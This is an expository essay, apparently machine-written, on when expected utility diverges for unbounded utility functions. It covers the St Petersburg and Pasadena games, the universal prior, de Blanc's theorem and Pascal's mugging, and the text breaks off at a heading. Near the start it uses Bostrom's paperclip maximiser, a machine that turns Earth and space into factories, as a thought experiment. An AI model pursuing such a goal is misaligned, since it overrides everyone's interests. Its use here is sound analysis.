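# Unbounded utility over experiences and paperclip counts: when expected utility diverges and what weighting by measure changes

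## When does an expected utility exist?

Expected utility theory is the standard account of rational choice under uncertainty. An agent that follows it assigns each possible outcome a number, called its utility. The expected utility of an act is the sum of the utilities of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by that outcome's probability, and the agent picks the act with the highest expected utility. This sum always exists when there are finitely many outcomes with finite utilities, but it may not when there are infinitely many outcomes. If utilities grow fast enough relative to how fast probabilities shrink, the sum is infinite or undefined, and the agent can no longer rank its options.

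Mathematicians and philosophers have argued about such cases since 1713. The problem can arise for any agent whose utility is unbounded in some quantity, such as the total value of all experiences or the number of objects of some kind. One proposed solution weights the things in all possible worlds by a measure that totals at most one. Utility then stays bounded, provided that the values of the individual things are bounded too.

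In symbols, which follow the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice*, the expected utility of an act $A$ is

$$EU(A) = \sum_{o} P_A(o)\,U(o),$$

where $P_A(o)$ is the probability of outcome $o$ if the agent does $A$, and $U(o)$ is the utility of $o$. The encyclopedia's example is a walker who gives rain a probability of 0.6. Carrying an umbrella has utility 5 in any weather. Leaving it at home has utility 0 in rain and 10 in sunshine, so its expected utility is 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 10 = 4, and the walker should take the umbrella. Now change the three utilities from 5, 0 and 10 to 4, 2 and 8. Their order is the same as before, yet leaving the umbrella now wins by 4.4 to 4. The gaps between utilities therefore matter as well as their order. Two changes never affect a verdict: multiplying every utility by the same positive number, and adding the same number to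 every utility. Neither can give a ceiling to a utility function that lacks one, so having a ceiling is a real feature of an agent's preferences and does not depend on the choice of units.

The formula doesn't specify what the agent cares about. The standard example of an agent with an alien goal is the paperclip maximiser from Nick Bostrom's *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2003). This machine's goal is to maximise the number of paperclips, and it turns the Earth, and then more and more of space, into paperclip factories. His later paper *The Superintelligent Will* (2012) argues more generally that more or less any level of intelligence can go with more or less any final goal. The example is useful for decision theory because the machine's goal doesn't refer to anyone's experience, so limits on how much pleasure or pain a mind can hold don't limit its utility. In the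 simplest version, its utility is the number of paperclips, $U(n) = n$, which makes it a count objective.

### Bounded, unbounded, infinite, integrable

A utility function is bounded if there is some number $M$ such that $|U(o)| \le M$ for every outcome $o$. It is unbounded if no such $M$ exists, even though every outcome has a finite utility. Each world contains a finite number of paperclips, but the count objective is unbounded because there is no largest possible count.

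Infinite utility at a single outcome is a separate problem from unbounded utility. In the classic case, Pascal's Wager, eternal life with God has infinite value, so any nonzero probability that God exists settles what to do. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on rivals to expected utility theory, *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022), treats infinite and unbounded utility as two ways in which a single challenge to the theory arises. Denying that anything could be infinitely valuable answers Pascal's Wager but doesn't solve the paperclip problem, because utility can grow without limit as the number of paperclips increases even if every outcome has finite utility.

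Integrability is a property of a utility function and a probability distribution taken together. $U$ is integrable under $P$ if

$$\sum_{o} P(o)\,|U(o)| < \infty,$$

that is, if the absolute value of utility has a finite expectation. A finite expected utility exists exactly when this condition holds. A bounded function meets it under every distribution, because the sum can never exceed $M$. A function with an infinite value at some outcome fails it as soon as that outcome has any positive probability.

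An unbounded utility function meets the condition under some distributions and fails it under others. There is always a distribution under which it fails, because some outcomes have utilities with absolute values of at least 2, 4, 8 and so on, and these can be assigned probabilities 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on. Each outcome then adds at least 1 to the probability-weighted sum of absolute utilities, so the sum diverges. Only a bounded function meets the condition under every distribution an agent might come to believe.

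### Three distributions over the number of paperclips

Suppose the paperclip counter does not know how many paperclips there are and assigns a probability to each number $n$. These probabilities sum to one, but the expected number of paperclips can still be infinite.

Suppose utility equals the number of paperclips, $n$, and $P(n) = 2^{-n}$ for $n = 1, 2, 3, \ldots$. The mean of a count equals the probability that the count is at least 1, plus the probability that it is at least 2, and so on, so the expected utility is 1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + ⋯ = 2. It is finite even though the utility function is unbounded, because each extra paperclip adds one to the utility and halves the probability.

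If the probability falls more slowly, in proportion to $1/n^2$, the mean diverges. The numbers $1/n^2$ add up to $\pi^2/6$, so $P(n) = 6/(\pi^2 n^2)$ is a proper distribution. It puts about 61% of its probability on a single paperclip and less than one part in a million on more than a million. But its mean is $6/\pi^2$ times the harmonic series 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4 + ⋯, which has no finite sum. The terms 1/3 + 1/4 add up to more than 1/2, as do the next four terms, the next eight, and so on, with each group twice as long as the last.

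The mean also diverges when all the probability is on powers of two, with $P(2^k) = 2^{-k}$ for every positive integer $k$. Each possibility contributes $2^k \times 2^{-k} = 1$ to the mean, so the mean is the infinite sum 1 + 1 + 1 + ⋯.

How much of the mean comes from worlds with at most $N$ paperclips?

| $N$ | $P(n) = 2^{-n}$ | $P(n) \propto 1/n^2$ | $P(2^k) = 2^{-k}$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| a thousand | 2.0 | 4.6 | 9 |
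| a million | 2.0 | 8.7 | 19 |
| $10^{12}$ | 2.0 | 17.1 | 39 |
| $10^{80}$ | 2.0 | 112.3 | 265 |

Even at $10^{80}$, the figures in the diverging columns are modest. Expected utility diverges only because of the far tail, the worlds the agent considers almost impossible.

The distribution on powers of two is the St Petersburg game. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The St. Petersburg Paradox* traces it to a letter Nicolaus Bernoulli wrote in 1713. The player flips a fair coin until it lands heads, and wins $2^k$ dollars if that happens on flip $k$. Every prize is finite, and the player wins at most 4 dollars with probability 3/4, but the expected winnings are infinite. A player who maximised expected winnings would therefore pay any finite fee to play once.

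Gabriel Cramér replied in 1728 that money matters less the more of it one has. If the value of a sum is its square root, the game has a finite expected value. In his version, with prizes of 1, 2, 4, 8 coins and so on, the series adds up to about 1.71, which is the square root of about 2.9, so the game is worth a sure 2.9 coins. (The encyclopedia gives 2.9 as the expected utility, but it is the equivalent sum of money.) In 1934 Karl Menger pointed out that larger prizes bring the problem back. With Cramér's square root, paying $4^k$ coins instead of $2^k$ makes the expected utility infinite again. Diminishing returns therefore help only if utility stays below some ceiling, and modern writers state the prizes directly in units of utility. This restatement changes nothing for an agent with a count objective, since its prizes are paperclips and it values the millionth as much as the first.

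### What divergence does to choice

To compute expected utility, one can weight each outcome's utility by its probability, sum the positive and negative terms separately, and add the two sums. If both sums are finite, the expected utility is finite. If only the positive sum diverges, the expected utility is $+\infty$, and if only the negative sum does, it is $-\infty$. If both diverge, the expected utility is undefined because $\infty - \infty$ has no value.

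The number of paperclips cannot fall below zero, so the paperclip counter's expectation is either finite or $+\infty$. All options with expectation $+\infty$ rank equally, even if one is clearly better than another. The philosopher Mark Colyvan illustrated this in 2008 with the Petrograd game, which pays one unit more than the St Petersburg game however the coin lands. Petrograd is plainly better, but both games have expectation $+\infty$, so an expected utility maximiser must be indifferent between them. Likewise, if the paperclip counter's expectation is already infinite, it stays infinite whether an act adds a billion paperclips to every possible world or destroys 99% of the paperclips in every world.

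Any nonzero probability that an offer of the St Petersburg game is genuine, however small, gives the option an infinite expectation, as Alan Hájek and Michael Smithson observed in 2012. The philosopher Richard Jeffrey dismissed the game on the grounds that whoever offers it is a liar, because no bank is large enough, but the agent would have to be certain of this to avoid the infinite expectation. An agent that never completely rules anything out may find that all its options have an expected utility of $+\infty$.

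If the good and bad tails both diverge, the expected utility is undefined. In the Pasadena game, which Harris Nover and Hájek devised in 2004, a coin is again flipped until it lands heads, on flip $n$. The player wins $2^n/n$ units of utility if $n$ is odd and loses $2^n/n$ if $n$ is even. Added in the order of the flips, the terms of the expectation are 1 − 1/2 + 1/3 − 1/4 + ⋯, which converges to the natural logarithm of 2, about 0.69. Adding the same terms with two losses after each gain halves the total. Bernhard Riemann proved that such a series can be reordered to give any total, including plus or minus infinity. Nothing in the game privileges one order, so the game has no expected utility. Neither does a version that pays one unit more in every case, even though that version is obviously preferable. An agent that values good experiences and disvalues bad ones can face this problem as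 well as ties.

The axioms of rational preference exclude infinitely good prizes, but they don't exclude every case in which expected utility diverges. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved in 1947 that an agent whose preferences among lotteries satisfy four axioms ranks them by expected utility. One of these axioms, continuity, says that for any three prizes in ascending order of preference, some lottery between the worst and the best is exactly as good as the middle one. An infinitely good prize violates this axiom. Suppose the other two prizes are 1 dollar and 2 dollars. Any chance of the infinite prize, however slight, is better than 2 dollars for sure, and without that chance the agent gets only 1 dollar, so no lottery between 1 dollar and the infinite prize is exactly as good as 2 dollars.

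The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on the paradox concludes from this argument that utility must be bounded. That conclusion follows only if the agent also ranks lotteries with infinitely many possible prizes, because finite utilities can produce an infinite expectation only in such lotteries. An agent that ranks only lotteries with finitely many prizes can satisfy all four axioms with $U(n) = n$.

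### Programs as hypotheses

The toy distributions had whatever tails suited the example. An agent that does not know what kind of world it inhabits needs probabilities for every hypothesis it could entertain, and algorithmic information theory offers a precise way to assign them. Rathmanner and Hutter (2011), in *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction*, explain the construction. A hypothesis is a computer program, and what it predicts is the program's output. To compare programs one fixes a universal machine $V$, a computer that can imitate any other. The Kolmogorov complexity of an object $x$ is the length in bits of the shortest program that outputs it:

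$$K(x) = \min_p \{\text{length}(p) : V(p) = x\}.$$

A thousand nines in a row have low complexity because a short loop can print them, while a thousand random digits have high complexity because a program that prints them must contain more or less the whole list.

The value of $K(x)$ depends on the choice of machine $V$. Switching to another machine adds at most the length of a program that lets the new machine simulate the old one, and this length is the same for every $x$. But for any complicated string, someone could build a contrived machine on which its complexity is 1. Rathmanner and Hutter exclude such machines as unnatural and concede that no rigorous definition of "natural" exists.

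The universal prior, which dates to Ray Solomonoff's 1964 work, gives a hypothesis $h$ the weight $2^{-K(h)}$. Each extra bit of complexity $K(h)$ halves the weight, but every computable hypothesis has a positive weight.

These weights can serve as probabilities only if their total is at most one. If every bit string counted as a program, the total would be infinite, because the two strings of length 1 would contribute 2 × 1/2 = 1, the four strings of length 2 another 4 × 1/4 = 1, and so on. The total stays within the limit if programs must be self-delimiting, meaning that no program is the beginning of another. The strings 0, 10, 110 and 111 form such a set, with weights 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/8.

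In general, the weights $2^{-\text{length}(p)}$ of self-delimiting programs add up to at most one, a result called the Kraft inequality. If the machine's input bits are fair coin flips, the input begins with a particular program of length $\ell$ with probability $2^{-\ell}$. It can't begin with two different programs, because one would have to be the beginning of the other, which self-delimiting programs rule out. The weights are therefore probabilities of mutually exclusive events, so their total is at most one. The total can be less than one because some sequences of flips never begin with a program.

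The Kraft inequality ensures that the probabilities in the universal prior sum to at most 1. This does not guarantee that a quantity has a finite mean under that prior, just as normalising $1/n^2$ did not guarantee a finite mean. For computable unbounded utility functions, the expectation diverges.

### Observer-moments and measure

So far the weights have applied to hypotheses about the world, but they can also apply to things inside worlds, such as experiences. The usual unit is the observer-moment, which Bostrom's *Observation Selection Theory*, a chapter of *Anthropic Bias*, defines as a brief time-segment of an observer. Bostrom leaves its exact length open because only proportions matter. In his example, a man with severe amnesia spends two hours in one room and one hour in another. Whether a moment lasts five seconds or an hour, two thirds of his moments fall in the first room, so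 at any time he should give probability 2/3 to being there. Bostrom suggests dividing observers into moments by subjective time instead of clock time, so that a mind running on a faster computer would have more observer-moments per second.

Measure is a weight on the things in all possible worlds, with a total of at most one. The universal prior provides one such weighting, in which the measure of an observer-moment is the probability that the universal machine, reading random bits, outputs a description of that moment. Moments with short descriptions have more measure than moments with long ones. UDASSA, a view about which experiences an observer should expect to have, uses this weighting.

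Measure resembles probability in its arithmetic but has a different meaning. Probability is divided among rival hypotheses, only one of which is true, whereas observer-moments with positive measure may all exist. Measure also differs from the quality of an experience, although Bostrom wonders in a footnote whether clearer or more intense moments should carry more weight, which would merge the two. If they are kept separate, measure is the weight of an observer-moment, and intensity is how good or bad the moment is per unit of that weight. The definition of measure also applies to things without minds, such as paperclips, because a program can output a description of a paperclip as well as one of an experience.

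## Why does the expected number of paperclips diverge?

The universal prior weights a hypothesis only by the length of its program, not by how many paperclips the program makes or how long it runs. A short program can make an enormous number of paperclips because it only needs instructions for computing the number. Making those instructions slightly longer can multiply the number by far more than it reduces the weight, so the expected number of paperclips diverges.

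### A short program for a huge number

Suppose the agent has seen some finite amount of data. One crude program that fits the data contains a complete record of everything the agent has observed, plays the record back, and then makes $2^k$ paperclips. Let $C$ be the number of bits that the record, the playback code and the paperclip loop take up together. The program must also contain the number $k$. Writing $k$ in binary takes about $\log k$ bits (logarithms here are to base 2). A self-delimiting program must also show where $k$ ends, and it can do so by first stating how many digits $k$ has, which takes about $2 \log\log k$ bits more. The whole program has a length of about

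$$C + \log k + 2\log\log k.$$

Take $C = 1{,}000$ and $k = 1{,}100$. Then $\log k$ is about 10.1 and $2\log\log k$ about 6.7, so the program has about 1,017 bits and a weight of about $2^{-1017}$. Its world contains $2^{1100}$ paperclips. This one hypothesis therefore adds about $2^{1100} \times 2^{-1017} = 2^{83}$ paperclips to the expected number, or roughly $10^{25}$. Larger values of $k$ add more:

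| $k$ | Program length in bits | Contribution to the expected number |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1,017 | $2^{-17}$ |
| 1,100 | 1,017 | $2^{83}$ |
| 2,000 | 1,018 | $2^{982}$ |
| 1,000,000 | 1,029 | $2^{998{,}971}$ |

From about $k = 1{,}017$ on, every term is greater than 1, so the sum is infinite.

A real agent's record would be much longer than a thousand bits, but the sum would still diverge. If the record takes a trillion bits, the terms pass 1 when $k$ is just over a trillion, and infinitely many larger terms follow. More observation doesn't eliminate these hypotheses, because each one reproduces the record exactly and so gives the data a probability of 1. Bayes' rule divides each hypothesis's prior weight by the total probability of the data, which is at most 1, so the weight can't fall.

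Powers of two are a modest choice. *Pascal’s Mugging*, an essay on tiny probabilities of vast stakes, uses a number that a simple machine can compute although it is a tower of exponents 7,625,597,484,987 threes tall. An unfinished note, *The trouble with unbounded utility functions*, applies the same construction to happy human lives. Its program plays back the observations and then runs one happy life $f(m)$ times, where $f$ grows far faster than any exponential but needs only a few lines of code. The weight is about $2^{-C}/m$, and the sum of $f(m)/m$ diverges. (The note allows only $\log m$ bits for $m$. A self-delimiting program needs slightly more, which makes no difference against such an $f$.)

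The divergence also follows from the St Petersburg game. As *Shannon Information and Kolmogorov Complexity* explains, the universal prior dominates every computable distribution, meaning that it gives each number at least some fixed fraction of the probability that the distribution does. The St Petersburg distribution, $P(2^k) = 2^{-k}$, is computable and has an infinite mean. A fixed fraction of an infinite mean is infinite, so the mean under the universal prior is also infinite.

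Penalising long programs more heavily does not stop the divergence. Suppose a program of length $\ell$ got the weight $2^{-2^{\ell}}$ instead of $2^{-\ell}$. The 1,017-bit hypothesis would then be harmless. But consider a program whose paperclip count is a tower of $m$ twos instead of $2^k$. Its length is about $C + \log m$, plus a few extra bits to mark where $m$ ends. Its weight falls roughly exponentially in $m$ while its count grows as a tower, so the terms again grow without limit. Steeper penalties fail in the same way against programs whose counts grow even faster.

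### De Blanc's theorem

Peter de Blanc (2007), in *Convergence of Expected Utilities with Algorithmic Probability Distributions*, proved that no computable penalty is steep enough. In his model the environment is an unknown function $h$ from natural numbers to natural numbers. The agent acts by choosing an input, the environment returns an output, and the agent's utility $U$ depends on that output. The agent has tried finitely many inputs and is considering an input $a$ that it has not tried. Its hypotheses include every computable function that agrees with the results so far, and each of these has a positive probability. The expected utility of $a$ is

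$$EU(a) = \sum_f p(f)\,U(f(a)).$$

The theorem needs one condition on the prior and one on the utility function. If all programs are numbered 0, 1, 2 and so on, there must be a computable function $\bar p$ such that, whenever program $n$ computes one of the functions that fit the data, $\bar p(n)$ is positive and no greater than that function's probability. The prior itself need not be computable. The universal prior meets this condition because a program's length can be computed from its text, and $2^{-\text{length}}$ is a lower bound on the weight. The utility condition is that $|U|$ must never fall below some unbounded computable function. The count objective $U(n) = n$ meets it because $U$ is itself computable and unbounded.

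The proof starts by defining $B(x)$ as the largest output that any of the programs numbered 0 to $x$ gives on input $a$, ignoring those that never finish. This function is related to the busy beaver numbers, which Tibor Radó introduced in 1962. For any computable function $f$, $B(x)$ is greater than $f(x)$ for infinitely many $x$.

To see why, suppose that $B$ exceeded $f$ only finitely often. Adding a large enough constant to $f$ would then give a computable function $F$ greater than $B$ everywhere. By Stephen Kleene's recursion theorem, a program can use its own number in its calculations, so some program, with number $r$, outputs $F(r)$ on every input. Program $r$ is among the programs numbered up to $r$, so $B(r)$ is at least $F(r)$. This contradicts the assumption that $F$ is greater than $B$ everywhere.

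To turn large numbers into hypotheses, de Blanc constructs another program, $G(n)$, for each program $n$. On inputs the agent has already tried, $G(n)$ returns the recorded results. On any other input, it runs program $n$ on $a$ and returns an output whose utility is at least as large, in absolute value, as the number program $n$ produced. For a paperclip counter, if program $n$ outputs a million, then under hypothesis $G(n)$ any untried action yields a million paperclips. If program $n$ finishes on input $a$, then $G(n)$ fits all the data, so it has a positive probability.

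It remains to compare the utilities with the probabilities. Let $q(x)$ be the largest value of $1/\bar p(G(y))$ for $y$ from 0 to $x$, rounded up. The function $q$ is computable, so $B(j)$ is at least $q(j)$ for infinitely many $j$. Take any such $j$, and let $u$ be the program, numbered $j$ or lower, whose output is $B(j)$. The hypothesis $G(u)$ has a utility of at least $B(j)$ in absolute value and a probability of at least $1/q(j)$. Its term in the sum is therefore at least

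$$\frac{B(j)}{q(j)} \ge 1$$

in absolute value. Since $B(j)$ grows without limit, infinitely many different hypotheses contribute terms of this size, and a series with infinitely many terms of size 1 or more cannot converge.

The published proof has a small gap. If program $n$ never finishes on input $a$, then $G(n)$ isn't a hypothesis, so $\bar p(G(n))$ could be zero and $q$ would then divide by zero. Skipping any program for which the bound is zero or negative fixes this, because such a bound shows that the program isn't a live hypothesis.

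A computable utility function is its own computable lower bound, and any bounded utility function has a finite expectation under any prior. So under a prior that meets the condition, the expected utilities of a computable utility function converge if and only if the function is bounded. Under the count objective, every untried action therefore has expected utility $+\infty$, and all such actions tie.

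### An attempted counterexample

The forum post *A simple counterexample to deBlanc 2007?* tries to refute the theorem with a list of environments $f_1, f_2, f_3, \ldots$, in which $f_i$ never returns more than $2^i$. The poster gives $f_i$ the probability $3/4^i$, and these probabilities add up to 1. With $U(n) = n$, the expected utility of any action is at most

$$\sum_{i=1}^{\infty} \frac{3}{4^i}\,2^i = 3,$$

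although the utility function is unbounded and computable.

The arithmetic is right, but the example breaks the theorem's assumption that the agent's hypotheses include every computable function that fits the finitely many observations so far. One commenter showed that the example's list of environments leaves some out. Whatever inputs the agent has tried, there is a function that matches $f_4$ on those inputs and does something quite different on all others. This function fits the observations as well as $f_4$ does, so it must also have a positive probability, but it isn't on the list. The poster accepted the objection and marked the counterexample as failed.

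Another commenter suggested making the probability of each hypothesis inversely proportional to its utility, so that no term could grow large. This conflicts with the condition on the prior, because a computable bound $\bar p(n)$ must return a number for every program, including those that never finish. No general method can identify all of those programs, so $\bar p(n)$ can't be computed by running each program to the end to find its utility.

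A third participant thought this made the theorem easy to oversell, since it oddly requires that one can compute a program's probability without knowing whether the program is a meaningful hypothesis. This requirement limits the theorem to priors that depend only on the text of a hypothesis's program, as the universal prior does, and excludes priors that also depend on how much the program produces.

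### Utility over perceptions and utility over worlds

In the 2007 model, the agent acts once and its utility depends on a single number it gets back. *Convergence of Expected Utility for Universal AI* (de Blanc, 2009) extends the result to an agent that interacts with its environment indefinitely. At each step the agent acts and receives a perception, and its utility depends on the whole infinite sequence of perceptions. This is the setting of AIXI, Marcus Hutter's theoretical agent, which maximises expected reward under the universal prior.

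The condition on utility is now that, for every number $m$, some finite sequence of perceptions guarantees utility above $m$ whatever comes later, and that a program can verify this. De Blanc then builds environments that fit the agent's past perceptions and then give the agent such a sequence whatever it does. If utility is unbounded above in this sense, the expected utility of every policy is $+\infty$ or undefined, and if utility is also unbounded below, it is always undefined.

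*Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2025) extends AIXI from rewards to any continuous utility function and proves that an optimal policy exists. A utility function is continuous if a long enough initial stretch of the history determines its value to any desired precision. This result doesn't conflict with the 2009 theorem if actions and perceptions come from finite sets, because a continuous function of such histories always has a maximum and a minimum.

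A paperclip counter falls outside the 2009 theorem for a different reason: its utility doesn't depend on what it perceives. If two worlds give it the same perceptions but one has a billion more paperclips in a region it never sees, it prefers that one. A faulty sensor that reports a trillion paperclips adds nothing to its utility. De Blanc called utility over perceptions perhaps the most philosophically questionable assumption in his paper. He compared it to assuming that people care about their perceptions of their family and friends instead of the family and friends themselves. If utility depends on something other than perceptions, he wrote, his main result doesn't apply, and whether expected utility is finite will depend on the utility function.

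The argument carries over to utility over worlds under two conditions. Let each hypothesis be a program $w$ that generates a world, and let $N(w)$ be the number of paperclips in that world, assumed finite. First, the prior must again give each program at least some positive weight that can be computed from its text. Second, $N(w)$ must have a computable lower bound that is itself unbounded over the programs that fit the agent's observations. Then, for any $m$, one can search for a program whose world is certain to contain at least $m$ paperclips. With this search in place of $G$, the rest of the 2007 proof still works.

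The count objective appears to meet the second condition. If it includes every paperclip that ever exists, one can run a world program for a while and count the paperclips made so far, which gives a lower bound on the total. This requires a computable test for whether part of a program's output is a paperclip. The agent must also accept that worlds with a hard-coded past can contain real paperclips.

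An agent that rejected such worlds would still face the problem. Another program could simulate the laws of physics that best explain the agent's observations and add a region with $2^k$ paperclips, too far away to affect those observations. The addition lengthens the program by a fixed number of bits for the region and about $\log k + 2\log\log k$ bits for $k$. The result may even be shorter than the crude program, because good physical laws compress the record of observations.

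### Subtracting one action from another

Actions could in principle be comparable even if each has an infinite expectation. Instead of computing two totals, the agent could take the difference between actions $a$ and $b$ in each world and average the differences:

$$\sum_w P(w)\,\bigl[N(w,a) - N(w,b)\bigr],$$

where $N(w,a)$ is the number of paperclips in world $w$ if the agent does $a$. This handles some cases well. It ranks the Petrograd game above the St Petersburg game, by exactly one unit. It also removes the particular hypotheses that de Blanc used in 2007. In each of those, every untried action has the same result, so the difference between two untried actions is zero.

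But other hypotheses make the huge number depend on the action. For example, a program could play back the record and then make $2^k$ paperclips if the agent does $a$ and none if it does $b$. Checking which action the agent took requires a fixed number of extra bits, say 20. With $C = 1{,}000$ and $k = 1{,}100$, this hypothesis adds about $2^{63}$ to the average difference, and larger values of $k$ add more, so the positive terms have an infinite sum. Other programs make the paperclips if the agent does $b$ instead of $a$, so the negative terms also have an infinite sum. The average difference is therefore $\infty - \infty$, which is undefined.

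The two families would have to match exactly to cancel. If the program that rewards $b$ is one bit longer than its counterpart, its weight is half as large, and the pair sums to half of the positive term. At $k = 1{,}100$ that is still $2^{62}$ paperclips, and the remainder grows with $k$. Even with equal weights, the cancellation would depend on adding up the worlds in matched pairs, and there is no reason to prefer that order, just as in the Pasadena game.

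Discounting the future doesn't by itself prevent divergence either, although some participants in the forum discussions took the 2009 theorem as an argument for giving less weight to later events. The 2007 model contains no passage of time, and its sum still diverges. In a model with time, a hypothesis can place all $2^k$ paperclips in the next second, before any discounting takes effect. Discounting produces a finite sum if there is also a limit on how much utility each period can contain, but then total utility is bounded.

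### Thinner tails and fewer hypotheses

If the problem comes from the combination of prior and utility function, changing the prior could fix it. A commenter on the essay *Uncommon Utilitarianism #3* describes an agent that gets one unit of utility for each planet and believes that the universe has exactly $n$ planets with probability $2^{-n}$. The agent's utility is unbounded, but its expected utility is 2, as with paperclips under the same distribution.

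Integrability also survives learning, as *Unconditionally Convergent Expected Utility* shows. If the agent observes evidence $Y$ with positive probability, then

$$\sum_X P(X \mid Y)\,|U(X)| \;\le\; \frac{1}{P(Y)} \sum_X P(X)\,|U(X)|.$$

If the expected number of planets is 2 and the agent sees something that had a probability of one in a thousand, the new expectation is at most 2,000. So an agent that starts with a finite expectation never reaches an infinite one through a finite amount of evidence. As the post's author suspected, the same holds with probability 1 for an infinite stream of evidence, because the possible later expectations must average out to the original one.

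Such a prior is hard to justify. A reply to the planets example objected that it requires a very strange universal prior that penalises large things and large numbers. Under $P(n) = 2^{-n}$, an agent would need about a hundred billion bits of evidence to consider a hundred billion planets as likely as one, and it would conclude that its telescopes were broken long before it had that much.

But a much milder penalty is enough. If $P(n)$ is proportional to $1/n^3$, the expected number of planets is about 1.4, and the same hundred billion planets require only about 110 bits of evidence. The remaining objection is that the right prior now depends on what the agent values. Under $1/n^3$, an agent whose utility is $n$ has a finite expectation, but one whose utility is $n^2$ does not. Two agents with the same evidence would need different beliefs about the number of planets just because they value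 planets differently. A commenter on *Unconditionally Convergent Expected Utility* made the related complaint that the probabilities are made up to get the desired result instead of coming from any rational process.

A prior of this kind avoids de Blanc's theorem by violating the condition on $\bar p$. Suppose an agent considers all programs but never assigns a program that yields $n$ planets a probability greater than a fixed multiple of $1/n^3$. A computable positive lower bound on these probabilities would give a computable upper bound on how many planets each program that halts could yield, and the busy beaver argument rules out any such upper bound. The agent therefore can't compute even a positive lower bound on its probabilities from the program text.

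De Blanc also suggested using a smaller hypothesis space, since perhaps not every computable environment deserves consideration. The forum counterexample would work with a smaller space. One participant noted that the agent would then need to give zero probability to hypotheses whose only flaw is implausibility, such as the laws of physics failing on one particular day. The agent could never raise those probabilities above zero, whatever evidence it saw.

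A cutoff also gives a finite answer, but one that depends heavily on where the cutoff is set. If the agent rules out every world with more than $2^{1100}$ paperclips, then under the numbers above, the playback programs alone contribute about $2^{84}$ expected paperclips. If the cutoff is $2^{1200}$, they contribute about $2^{184}$. In both cases nearly all of the total comes from worlds just below the cutoff, so the agent's choices would depend mainly on its beliefs about the largest worlds it was willing to consider.

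### Utilities that no program can compute

The theorem does not apply to unbounded utility functions that have no unbounded computable lower bound. In 2009 de Blanc gave the example of a utility function equal to the Kolmogorov complexity of a sequence of perceptions, which is unbounded but gives every policy a finite expected utility. Whether this holds depends on the prior.

It seems to hold for the example prior in his paper, at least for computable policies. That prior gives program number $i$ a weight proportional to $2^{-i}$, where $i$ is the program's position in a list, not its length. Writing down $i$ takes only about $\log i$ bits, so this prior penalizes complexity much more steeply than the universal prior does. A ten-bit program has a number of around a thousand, so its weight is around $2^{-1000}$, compared with $2^{-10}$ under the universal prior. The perceptions that result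 from a fixed computable policy in environment $i$ have complexity at most about $\log i + 2\log\log i$ plus a constant. The sum of these complexities over all $i$, each multiplied by $2^{-i}$, is finite.

The mean complexity is also finite for many ordinary distributions. According to *Information vs Dimension* (2024), the mean complexity of a computable distribution with finite entropy equals its entropy up to a constant. Entropy is roughly the average number of bits needed to report an outcome. The distribution $P(n) = 2^{-n}$ has an entropy of 2 bits, so its mean complexity is finite.

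But the remark fails if outcomes are finite strings $x$ with the universal weights $2^{-K(x)}$. Kohtaro Tadaki (2008), in *The Tsallis entropy and the Shannon entropy of a universal probability*, proved that

$$\sum_x K(x)\,2^{-K(x)} = \infty.$$

His proof assumes that the sum is finite, with a value of at most $d$. Dividing each term by $d$ then gives a new set of weights, $K(x)\,2^{-K(x)}/d$, whose total is at most 1. A program can approximate these weights from below, at least for all but finitely many strings. The universal prior dominates every such set of weights, so there is a constant $c$ with

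$$\frac{K(x)\,2^{-K(x)}}{d} \le c\,2^{-K(x)}$$

for all those strings. Cancelling $2^{-K(x)}$ leaves $K(x) \le cd$. But Kolmogorov complexity has no upper limit, so the sum can't be finite. Tadaki's theorem is more general and covers much slower growth. Even if utility were the logarithm of the logarithm of $K(x)$, rounded down to a whole number, its expectation under these weights would be infinite.

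Some unbounded utility functions do have finite expectations under the universal prior, but they grow extremely slowly. If every world contains finitely many paperclips, the probability of at least $n$ paperclips falls to zero as $n$ increases. So there is a threshold $n_1$ that the count reaches with probability at most 1/2, a higher threshold $n_2$ that it reaches with probability at most 1/4, and so on. Let utility be the number of thresholds reached. This function is unbounded, and its expectation is at most 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + ⋯ = 1. By the argument above, though, the expectation would diverge if utility had an unbounded computable lower bound, so the thresholds must grow faster than any computable function. The agent would be indifferent between making one more paperclip and making a billion more if neither brought the count to the next threshold.

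## Does a penalty on large influence make the sum converge?

The priors that gave a finite expectation in the examples above made large worlds improbable. In 2007 the economist Robin Hanson suggested penalizing large influence instead. A large world can still be probable if a short program generates it, but any given agent is unlikely to be the one who decides the fate of everyone in it. Hanson was replying to a thought experiment in which a mugger threatens to harm an enormous number of people.

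### Pascal's mugging

*Pascal's Mugging*, an essay by Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about AI and rationality, imagines a stranger who demands five dollars and threatens otherwise to use magic powers from outside the Matrix to simulate and kill a vast number of people. That number is far larger than even the tower of 7,625,597,484,987 threes. The threat is more complex than it sounds, because a program for it must describe an outer world with huge computers and a stranger who can reach from our world into that one. That might take hundreds or thousands of bits. But specifying the number of lives adds only a few more bits, so the expected loss from refusing is still enormous, and an agent that counts lives will hand over the five dollars.

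A common reply is that the stranger could equally kill the people because he was paid, so the two possibilities cancel. Yudkowsky (2013) answers in *Pascal's Muggle* that even if they cancelled exactly beforehand, hearing the stranger promise one outcome and not the other would be slight evidence and would upset the balance.

Bostrom's *Pascal's Mugging* (2009) is a dialogue in which the mugger's promise would benefit only one person, Blaise Pascal. Pascal values every happy day of his life equally, without limit, and his wallet is worth one happy day to him. He thinks there is a 1 in 10 quadrillion chance that the mugger has magic powers and will use them to keep any promise. The mugger offers 1,000 quadrillion extra happy days for the wallet. The offer is worth $10^{18} \times 10^{-16} = 100$ happy days in expectation, so Pascal hands over the wallet.

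Yudkowsky thinks this number is too small to show the problem, since he would give a stranger's magic powers a probability below one in $10^{18}$ anyway. He thinks the problem starts with numbers like a googolplex, $10^{10^{100}}$, because nobody can claim that the mugger's story takes a googol ($10^{100}$) bits to write down. If Pascal makes a mistake in the dialogue, it is agreeing to a single probability for every promise, whatever its size. Earlier, he gave one chance in 1,000 to getting 100 livres back and a much lower chance to getting 20,000. If his probability had kept falling at least as fast as the promises grew, the mugger would have gained nothing by raising the offer.

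### Hanson's counting argument

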